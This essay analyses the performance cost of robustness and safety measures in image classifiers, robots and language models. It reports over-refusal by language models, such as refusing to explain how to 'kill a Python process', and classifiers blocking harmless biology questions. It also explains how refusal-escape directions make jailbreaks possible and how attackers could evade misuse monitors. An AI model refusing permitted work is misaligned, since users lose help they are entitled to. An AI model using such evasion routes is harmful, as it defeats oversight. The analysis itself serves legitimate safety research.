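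The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption that fails if large numbers can be factored quickly, as a large quantum computer could do. There is also no evidence that ordinary tasks such as recognising cats require solving a cryptographic problem. The construction proves that robustness can be computationally hard to achieve, but it doesn't show how much of the measured drop in performance this hardness explains.

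### A conditional theorem for language models

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, derive a conflict between safety and usefulness in language models. Their uncertainty set consists of small changes to the embeddings of a harmful request that do not alter how the model interprets the request's harmful meaning. They call such a change a refusal-escape direction if it moves the model from refusing towards answering. An ideal model would have none, because its refusal would depend only on the harmful meaning.

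A model uses the same attention and feed-forward layers for harmful and harmless requests. These layers would have to compute a certain function $E_h$ near harmful requests to remove every refusal-escape direction there, and a function $E_b$ near harmless requests for the model to keep answering them well. By the theorem, no setting of the parameters meets both requirements exactly if $E_h$ and $E_b$ are different functions.

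The proof uses a property of analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point. If two analytic functions are equal on a small open region, they are equal on the whole connected region around it. For example, an analytic function that equals $x^2$ between 0 and 1 must also equal 4 at $x = 2$. The layers' behavior near harmful requests therefore determines their behavior near harmless ones.

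The result depends on three assumptions:

- Near each harmful request, the model's interpretation of the harm is sensitive only to certain directions of change, at least to a first approximation.
- The relevant functions are analytic on one connected region that contains both the harmful and the harmless requests. Some networks have units that switch abruptly on and off, or send different inputs through different parts. For these, the region has to stay within one fixed pattern of switches and routes.
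- $E_h$ and $E_b$ differ. Chen and colleagues consider this the usual case but do not prove it for every real model.

The theorem's biggest limitation is that it covers only the exact elimination of refusal-escape directions. An analytic function can approximate one target arbitrarily closely near harmful requests and another near harmless ones, provided the regions are separate. The theorem therefore allows a model to have negligible refusal-escape directions and remain almost as useful as before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice. Their experiments on five open models examine how jailbreaks use these directions, but do not measure any loss of usefulness.

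### What image classifiers give up

On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they did in 2018. Lechner and colleagues compare an ordinary network, with over 96% accuracy on these images, with the winner of a 2018 robustness competition, which had 89%. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 list reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. Compared with an ordinary network at 96%, the loss has shrunk from seven points to between two and three. The loss is larger compared with the best ordinary networks, which have also improved.

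Developers can choose other points on this trade-off. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists a mixed classifier, which combines an accurate network with a robust one, with 95.23% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 68.06% under AutoAttack. It is 1.6 points more accurate than Bunzel's top model on unaltered pictures and about seven points less accurate under attack.

An older comparison of ordinary networks suggested a strict trade-off. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet models and fitted a formula for the average $\ell_\infty$ distance an attack needed to fool them:

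$$\text{distance} = \big[4.3\,\ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 8.5\big]\times 10^{-2}.$$

According to this formula, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% halves the distance. But the formula also gives a distance of zero at an accuracy of about 86%, which later models have passed, so it cannot hold in general. It describes differences between network designs, none of them trained to be robust, so it does not measure how much robust training reduces accuracy.

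Requiring a proof of robustness can reduce a model's performance much further. Certified training by convex relaxation tracks the entire set of perturbed inputs through the network. At each layer, it replaces the exact set of possible activations with a larger convex set that is easier to compute with. Training then lowers the worst loss over the final set. If every point in that set gives the right label, the network is provably robust on that input.

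*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares certified training with adversarial training, using AutoAttack to measure the robust error of both. The table gives the largest increases in error that the paper reports for certified training.

| Pictures | Uncertainty set | Extra errors on unaltered pictures | Extra errors under attack |
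|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 | 2 points | None; fewer than with adversarial training |
| Handwritten digits | $\ell_2$, 0.75 | 2 points | 6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255, or $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 25 points | 15 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255, or $\ell_2$, 5/255 | 35 points | 20 points |

Certified training does worse on both measures even at the small radii used for photographs, probably partly because it uses enlarged uncertainty sets. Filling in the gaps of an uncertainty set does not worsen the solution when the constraint is linear, but a neural network has a nonlinear step after each layer. Training on the enlarged sets has to protect against activations that no allowed input can cause, just as treating two copies of one input as independent creates false alarms.

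The relaxation is loosest for units that some perturbations switch on and others switch off. De Bartolomeis and colleagues linked the number of these unstable units to the difference between the two methods. The difference also grew when the radius was larger or the classes were closer together. In an artificial task with two concentric spheres, it reached 30 points on unaltered inputs and 35 under attack.

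The comparison is slightly unfair to certified training, because AutoAttack may miss some failures of an adversarially trained network, while a certificate covers every attack in the ball. Missed failures probably don't account for the whole 15-point gap. Certified methods may also have improved since 2023.

### A robot that follows people

For a robot, completing a task matters more than accuracy on individual inputs. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a real robot that follows a person around. One of its networks recognises the hand gestures that turn following on and off, and another converts 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movement commands.

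For the second network, driving forward with an object within 20 centimetres in front of it counted as an absolute failure. At safety level 1, the uncertainty set contains readings in which three neighbouring laser rays are that short and the others measure up to 3 metres. At level 2, one short ray is enough, and at level 3 the other rays may measure up to 4 metres. The researchers used a convex relaxation to guarantee that the networks avoid this failure, then tested each one in seven scenarios, including a narrow hallway.

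| Safety level | Accuracy on held-out readings | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The unprotected network did best, but the researchers found readings that made it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The level 3 network was right on only 57.3% of its training data. It had failed to learn the task, and loose bounds may partly explain this.

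This loss in performance also results largely from building the guarantee into the network. A few lines of ordinary code could instead block every forward command when a front ray is shorter than 20 centimetres, which would enforce the requirement on all three sets without changing how the robot drives elsewhere.

For the gesture network, the uncertainty sets were $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 1 or 2, meaning each colour value could change by up to one or two levels out of 255. Across the seven scenarios, the robot misread two gestures after ordinary training, two after training with radius 1, and 18 after training with radius 2. Training with radius 1 lowered accuracy on held-out pictures from 98.4% to 92.8%, but did not visibly change the robot's performance.

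### Driving, gestures and the order of magnitude

In 2022, Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained 456 models for simulated driving, gesture recognition and the laser task. They conclude in the abstract that the loss of nominal accuracy "outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude".

According to the introduction, the newer methods improved the trade-off by single-digit amounts, and the harm from adversarial training was about ten times larger than these improvements. This does not mean that the models lost ten points of accuracy for each point of robustness they gained. The gesture results show the difference between these two ratios. In those results, the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, and the AWP method also perturbs the network's parameters during training.

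| Network | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, radius 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial with AWP, radius 8 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different images, so a network can score higher under attack than without one. For ResNet50, adversarial training lowered nominal accuracy by 25 points and raised accuracy under attack by 75 points. If every error matters equally, this is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about a quarter of the inputs.

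ViT-Large is a counterexample to the paper's general conclusion. With AWP, it was at least as accurate on unaltered pictures as after ordinary training, and far more robust. It was about five points less accurate than ViT-Small, the best ordinarily trained network, so the break-even share of attacked inputs falls to between 5% and 6%. ViT-Large is by far the largest of the networks, with 304 million parameters, which fits the theory that robust networks have to be large.

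Adversarial training did much worse in the driving tests, where networks steered a simulated car from camera images and researchers counted how often it left the road. No attacker was present. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions like those in the training data, but no network trained with a large attack radius drove safely. None of the adversarially trained networks could handle autumn or night, which were missing from the training data. Training against small pixel changes thus made the networks less robust to a change of season.

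On the laser task, increasing the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised accuracy at safety level 2 only from 76.3% to 78.5%. Accuracy with ordinary training rose by about as much, so the gap between the two stayed near seven points. Earlier tests on the physical robot suggested that it needed at least 80% accuracy.

These networks learned from only about 2,000 gesture pictures and 2,700 laser readings. The progress on CIFAR-10 since then would probably help with the gestures if developers have more data and larger models. It gives less reason to expect better driving in autumn, because the CIFAR-10 benchmark still tests only small changes to each picture.

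### Refusals and harmful answers in 21 language models

For a chat assistant, the most visible cost is over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models on fixed collections of harmless and harmful prompts and found almost no correlation between the share of harmless prompts a model refused and the share of harmful prompts it answered unsafely ($r = -0.032$). These are results for four of the models on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that look risky.

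| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The audit is good evidence that many refusals don't make a model safer. Llama-3-8B refused 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen-2.5-7B and was no safer on the harmful ones. An older Llama model refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. The refusals are also unevenly distributed. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

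The correlation doesn't show that a developer can make a given model safer without losing anything, because it compares models from different developers. Suppose a skilled developer can choose between 1% over-refusal with 2% harmful answers and 3% over-refusal with 1% harmful answers. A less skilled developer can choose between 10% over-refusal with 3% harmful answers and 20% over-refusal with 1.5% harmful answers. Each can halve its harmful answers only by over-refusing more, yet the correlation between the two rates across the four options is just 0.06.

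The correlation in the published OR-Bench results also depends heavily on one outlier, Airavata-7B, which did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation is about −0.38, which is consistent with a moderate trade-off but could be due to chance because there are so few models.

The rate of harmful answers is also hard to measure. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and the over-refusal rates from the two judges were almost perfectly correlated ($r = 0.990$), but the rates of harmful answers were only weakly correlated ($r = 0.356$). For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Random errors of this kind push a correlation towards zero, even if the true rates are closely related.

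Most importantly, the uncertainty set was a fixed list of prompts, and no one searched for wordings that would get past a particular model's refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B might therefore still fail against almost any determined attacker, despite its low rate of harmful answers. Training or guarding models against attacks has reduced their helpfulness by widely varying amounts. The first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and a later system refused 0.05%, while one version of WARDEN left Llama-3-8B answering only 65% of simple harmless requests.

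### Lost ability

Refusal rates also don't measure any decline in the quality of the answers a model does give. When Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B against changes to its embeddings, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 59% to 56%. A knowledge test may understate the damage to reasoning, where errors accumulate over many steps. If a problem takes 20 steps and training lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, the chance of solving the whole problem falls from 90% to 82%.

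The drawbacks of robustness depend on where developers put the protection. Safety training changes parameters that the model also uses for mathematics and programming. A separate classifier leaves those parameters alone, so the answers it lets through are as good as before, and its drawbacks are refusals and extra computation.

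## Whether worst-case guarantees cost more than they return

Ordinary users notice lost accuracy and wrongly refused questions every day, whereas protection against attacks helps only when somebody attacks. This suggests an argument that worst-case guarantees are a net loss:

1. Protection lowers performance on every use.
2. It pays off only in rare cases.
3. Attackers respond by moving outside the protected set, so it pays off even less than its designers expect.
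4. Other measures limit the damage more cheaply.

If all of this is true, a developer who insists on a guarantee ends up with a worse system that is hardly any safer. But different people defend different premises, and some of them would not accept the conclusion.

### Who holds the premises

Lechner and colleagues give the clearest support for the first premise. They say earlier experiments on robots showed a "net loss" in overall performance from adversarial training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls this loss a "robustness tax". One of its examples is DensePure, the leading certified method for ImageNet in 2022, which labelled 84% of unaltered pictures correctly. Ordinary networks had already reached that accuracy in 2018.

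The premise is much weaker for a separate classifier, which leaves the model unchanged. The classifier adds refusals and computation, and the company may have to store conversations to investigate attacks, but these drawbacks are small compared with the 25 points of accuracy that one gesture-recognition network lost.

Gilmer and colleagues come close to asserting the second premise, since they found no real system where an attack had to be undetectable. If attackers don't need to stay inside a small norm ball, protection there will rarely be useful. However, the number of attacks depends partly on the protection. Years without a robbery don't show that a bank's vault is useless. This objection is strong for jailbreaks, which can be worth a lot of money, but weak for tiny changes to a robot's camera images, which hardly anyone has a motive to make.

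Rando and colleagues support the third premise for language models, where attackers can use any text. If attackers can change the model itself, they can also retrain it or remove parts of the network, and they don't need to preserve its other abilities. But switching to another attack takes effort, and the new one may not work as well. The premise counts against worst-case guarantees only if the second-best attack is nearly as good as the best.

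### Catching misuse without a robust model

Ryan Greenblatt makes a detailed case for the fourth premise in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. He considers a company that sells access to a powerful model that is no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2, two models from 2023. His main example is a small group that wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the expertise, and needs hundreds or thousands of answers from the model. He proposes that the company should:

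1. Remove the relevant biology from the main model's training data, and check that the model knows little about it.
2. Offer a second model that has this knowledge, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who have proved their identity.
3. Run several different AI monitors on the questions and answers, and have human experts read the most suspicious ones.
4. Ban anyone who tries to jailbreak the model or get help with a weapon, and report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

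The monitors can be quite unreliable, because the group needs many answers and the company needs to catch only one query. If the monitors catch each harmful query independently with probability $d$, the chance of catching a group that needs $n$ queries is

$$1 - (1-d)^n.$$

With $d = 5\%$ and $n = 100$, this is 99.4%. Greenblatt assumes a threshold at which people would have to read only one query in 1,000.

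If 200 groups try, there is still a 70% chance that at least one of them gets all 100 answers. Greenblatt therefore suggests that the company shut down the service or greatly strengthen it once more than three investigations are open. The chance that one of the first four groups succeeds is only about 2%, so this rule helps a lot if the groups come one at a time and the company catches them quickly.

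The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. An attacker who finds a wording that every monitor misses can use it for all 100 queries. If a tenth of the groups have such a wording, at least a tenth succeed, no matter how many answers they need. FAR.AI raises the same concern about alignment methods that use one AI system to check another, since the checker can be exploitable too. Greenblatt answers that attackers can't practise on the real monitors without risking a ban. He would also make the monitors differ and hide part of the text from some of them. But attackers can still practise on a copy built from open models.

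Greenblatt acknowledges that his plan does nothing about open-weight models, and that allowing customers to retrain the model makes monitoring harder. The plan also works badly if a few excellent answers are enough to cause harm, because the chance of catching the group falls to 40% if it makes only ten queries. He doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but says the disagreement may depend on this point. Cybercrime is easier to manage because the main danger is that the model makes labour cheaper for many attacks. He suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might only require the company to stop harmful queries from exceeding 100,000.

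Greenblatt writes that better robustness would still help considerably. A more robust model forces attackers to make more attempts, and each attempt gives the monitors another chance to catch them. If a jailbreak takes ten attempts, monitors that catch 5% of attempts will catch 40% of attackers. If it takes 60 attempts, they will catch 95%. Similarly, Anthropic aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 slow and costly enough that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

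The plan also covers only misuse. If a model pursues harmful aims of its own, there is no customer to ban or prosecute.

### A break-even calculation

Whether protection is worth its price depends on the numbers. Let $N$ be the number of uses, $v$ the value of each and $c$ the share of that value lost to protection. Let $L$ be the damage from a serious failure, and let protection reduce its probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Protection is worthwhile if

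$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > c\,N\,v.$$

If a system is used a billion times and each use is worth $0.10, protection that reduces this value by 1% costs $1 million. If the protection also cuts the chance of a $10 billion failure from 0.1% to 0.01%, it prevents $9 million of expected damage, nine times its cost.

Now suppose most attackers find another way in, so the chance falls only to 0.095%. Protection then prevents just $0.5 million of expected damage and is a net loss. It breaks even when the remaining chance is 0.09%, so it stops being worthwhile once about 89% of the risk it was supposed to remove comes back by another route.

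The performance loss matters just as much. The latest system of Cunningham and colleagues refuses 0.05% of uses. If that is the only loss, protection costs $50,000 and is worthwhile even after the attackers switch. The first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers refused 44% of uses, and a loss that large would cost $44 million, which even the full reduction in risk can't justify.

A company can measure refusals within weeks of a release, but the probability of a $10 billion failure is largely guesswork. If the true reduction in that probability is a tenth of the estimate, the benefit falls from $9 million to $0.9 million, which also reverses the conclusion. This kind of calculation is therefore better for finding which assumption matters most than for settling the question.

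### Attackers with several routes

Attackers who fail with one prompt can try different wording, use another company's model, or do without AI. Extending the uncertainty set helps against different wording but not against the other two.

Testing protective measures one at a time can make each seem not worth its cost, even when they are worthwhile together. Suppose attackers have three routes, with a 0.1%, 0.095% and 0.04% chance of causing a $10 billion failure, and always take the available route with the highest chance. Blocking either of the first two costs $1 million. Blocking only the first reduces the expected loss by $500,000, and blocking only the second doesn't reduce it at all. Blocking both costs $2 million and reduces the expected loss by $6 million.

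| Routes blocked | Remaining chance | Damage prevented | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.095% | $0.5 million | $1 million | −$0.5 million |
| Second | 0.1% | None | $1 million | −$1 million |
| Both | 0.04% | $6 million | $2 million | +$4 million |

A company that judges each measure separately would reject both, even though together they are worth three times their cost. This is perhaps the best reply to the third premise. It also explains why a guarantee for a small set can be worth having as part of a larger system.

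There seem to be no direct measurements of how often attackers switch models, but a case from June 2026 gives some indication. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration. An attacker whom Fable 5 had refused would have lost very little by switching to one of them.

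Anthropic took this as evidence that the bypass was minor, but it also implies that blocking this behaviour had prevented little harm. The company still trained a new classifier, which stops the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Taken on its own, the change looks like a good example of the net-loss argument.

Anthropic defends such blocks as a "safety margin". Classifiers make mistakes, so the company blocks many requests that are probably harmless in order to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. This is a reasonable defence, but judging it requires knowing how many more dangerous requests the wider margin catches.

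The benefit also shrinks as other models catch up. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that restricting access to dangerous models is the wrong main approach beyond a couple of years. If she is right, safeguards and access controls mostly delay misuse. The delay is valuable mainly if people use it to repair software or prepare for pandemics.

### When the loss is irreversible

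The conclusion that protection isn't worthwhile in the switching example depends on the size of the failure. If the failure cost $20 billion instead of $10 billion, protection would break even. But some failures are hard to put a dollar value on because they would prevent everything that might have come later.

One can handle this case without putting a price on the disaster. Suppose a society releases one AI system after another. Each brings the same benefit, and each has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster that ends the series. The expected number of releases is $1/p$, so a share $c$ of the benefit is worth giving up if

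$$\frac{1-c}{p_1} > \frac{1}{p_0}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c < 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

For a worst-case guarantee to be worthwhile, the share of performance lost must be smaller than the share of risk removed. Reducing the risk from 0.1% to 0.095% removes 5% of it, so a 1% loss of performance is worthwhile even though most attackers have switched.

This result depends on a very long future. Suppose something else has a 1% chance of ending the series at each release. Reducing the risk that the safeguard targets to 0.095% then lengthens the expected series by less than 0.5%, so a 1% loss is again too much. Reducing that risk to 0.01% lengthens the series by about 9%, which is still well worth the loss. Irreversibility therefore greatly strengthens the case for effective safeguards, but it doesn't justify every safeguard that reduces the risk only slightly.

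If the possible loss has no upper limit, the calculation stops giving useful answers, because even a tiny reduction in risk justifies any sacrifice if the loss is large enough. With an infinite loss, a 0.1% chance and a 0.01% chance have the same expected damage, so expected value can't be used to rank them. Small side effects also become decisive. A safeguard that blocks biologists might slightly delay a vaccine, and nobody can reliably compare the tiny increase in the chance of catastrophe from that delay with the tiny decrease from the safeguard.

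Expected value can still help with narrower questions. If every option risks the same disaster, one can compare the probabilities alone to find which measure removes the most risk per dollar. If $1 million spent on monitoring removes four times as much risk as $1 million spent on robust training, monitoring should come first. One can also set a maximum acceptable probability and look for the cheapest way to stay below it, as with a chance constraint in robust optimization. Neither method needs a value for the disaster, but somebody has to choose the budget or the maximum, because the expected-value calculation does not provide it.

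### Compared with no release

All these calculations compare a protected model with the same model without protection. The unprotected model is the wrong baseline if the developer would not release it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company had no plans to make Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, generally available. Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others access so they could find and repair flaws in important software. General release of models this capable would have to wait for safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

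Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with such safeguards. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they detect one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead, and the user is told. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share of requests affected may be quite different, because one session can contain many.

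The safeguards made the model less useful in up to one session in 20 than it would have been in an unrestricted release, but they made a better model available in at least 19 sessions out of 20 than if there had been no release. The break-even example shows when no release is the right baseline. The table assumes the same billion uses, worth $100 million in total, and counts only the additional risk from the release.

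| Decision | Chance of failure | Net value if a failure costs $10 billion | Net value if a failure costs $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | None | 0 | 0 |
| Release without safeguards | 0.1% | $90 million | −$400 million |
| Release with effective safeguards | 0.01% | $98 million | $49 million |
| Release with leaky safeguards | 0.095% | $89.5 million | −$376 million |

If a failure costs less than $100 billion, even the unprotected model is worth releasing, and the value of the safeguards is the damage they prevent. Between $100 billion and $990 billion, only the effectively protected model is worth releasing, so the safeguards create nearly all of its value. Above $990 billion, neither model is worth releasing.

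Leaky safeguards raise the first limit only from $100 billion to about $104 billion, and if people mistake them for effective ones, they can lead to a release that should not happen. The tests of Fable 5 were encouraging but not conclusive. Outside participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

The company had held back Mythos Preview, which suggests that withholding a model was a realistic alternative to releasing it. But this becomes a weaker baseline once competitors offer similar models, because users can go elsewhere and withholding one model prevents less harm.

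A demand for certainty could prevent models from being deployed at all. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 returned only on July 1. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the order was prompted by a possible jailbreak. It suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance, and warned that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

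Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but it is right about a target that a developer fails if there is even one bypass. A developer who had to meet that target could release nothing, and would give up the model's entire value for robustness. But the government's order does not necessarily mean it was demanding this. A pause of less than three weeks to find out how serious a bypass is does limited harm, and the government can lift it.

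### Who pays and who benefits

The same average loss can be spread across all uses or concentrated in a few. In the break-even example, a 1% loss could mean that every use is worth a tenth of a cent less, or that one use in 100 is worth nothing. Fable 5 was closer to the second case, because biologists got a worse service so that everyone else could have the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

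Many of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. Silicon Canals reported that the question "What are mitochondria" went to the older model, and a disease-modelling researcher said the classifier had reacted to sessions containing only the word "Hello". According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to the older model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep their data for 30 days. These gaps in testing also hurt the public, which relies on outsiders to check companies' claims.

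Worst-case guarantees mainly benefit the people an attack would have harmed, most of whom are not customers. A company that considered only its customers would therefore tend to provide too little protection. Fear of lawsuits or government orders can instead lead a company to block too much.

Blocking the wrong people can increase the danger. If security staff can't use a model to find flaws in their own software, attackers with another tool may find those flaws first. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a partial solution in which the next version is allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. This change and more precise classifiers reduced interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session in the company's programming tool, so part of the reduction came from allowing more uses. In biology, an update in August had already reduced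 how often the safeguards switched users to a weaker model by about 85%.

The remaining loss can be measured because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, compared with 42.0% for the earlier Fable 5. The safeguards thus lowered the score by about five points, but Fable 5.1 still scored almost 14 points higher than Fable 5. Users who care only about programming may reasonably see this as a delay in progress rather than a permanent loss.

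Companies can also reduce the loss by considering who is asking. Since October, Anthropic has offered three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks, and it has a similar programme for the life sciences. This works well for established organisations, but less well for students, small laboratories and people in countries where Anthropic does not offer such access.

Hidden restrictions burden many more people than visible ones do. Fable 5 initially had hidden limits on helping users develop advanced AI models. These would affect an estimated 0.03% of traffic, according to an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). But anyone who got a poor answer to a related question could wonder whether the limits were the cause. Anthropic made the limits visible within two days.

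For misuse, it usually makes sense to apply protections only to dangerous subjects. Suppose 2% of the billion uses concern such subjects, and protection reduces their value by a fifth. This costs $400,000, compared with $1 million for a 1% loss on everything. It is worthwhile even if attackers switch and the benefit is only $0.5 million. The saving depends on recognising the subject, though, and attackers will try to disguise it. Greenblatt's plan partly avoids this problem, because a main model that never learned the dangerous biology can't easily reveal it, whatever the prompt.

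The same approach does not work for a model that might act on harmful aims of its own, since the model could do so even while working on an accounting spreadsheet. Protection against that failure has to cover every kind of use, so it needs low enough overhead to apply everywhere.
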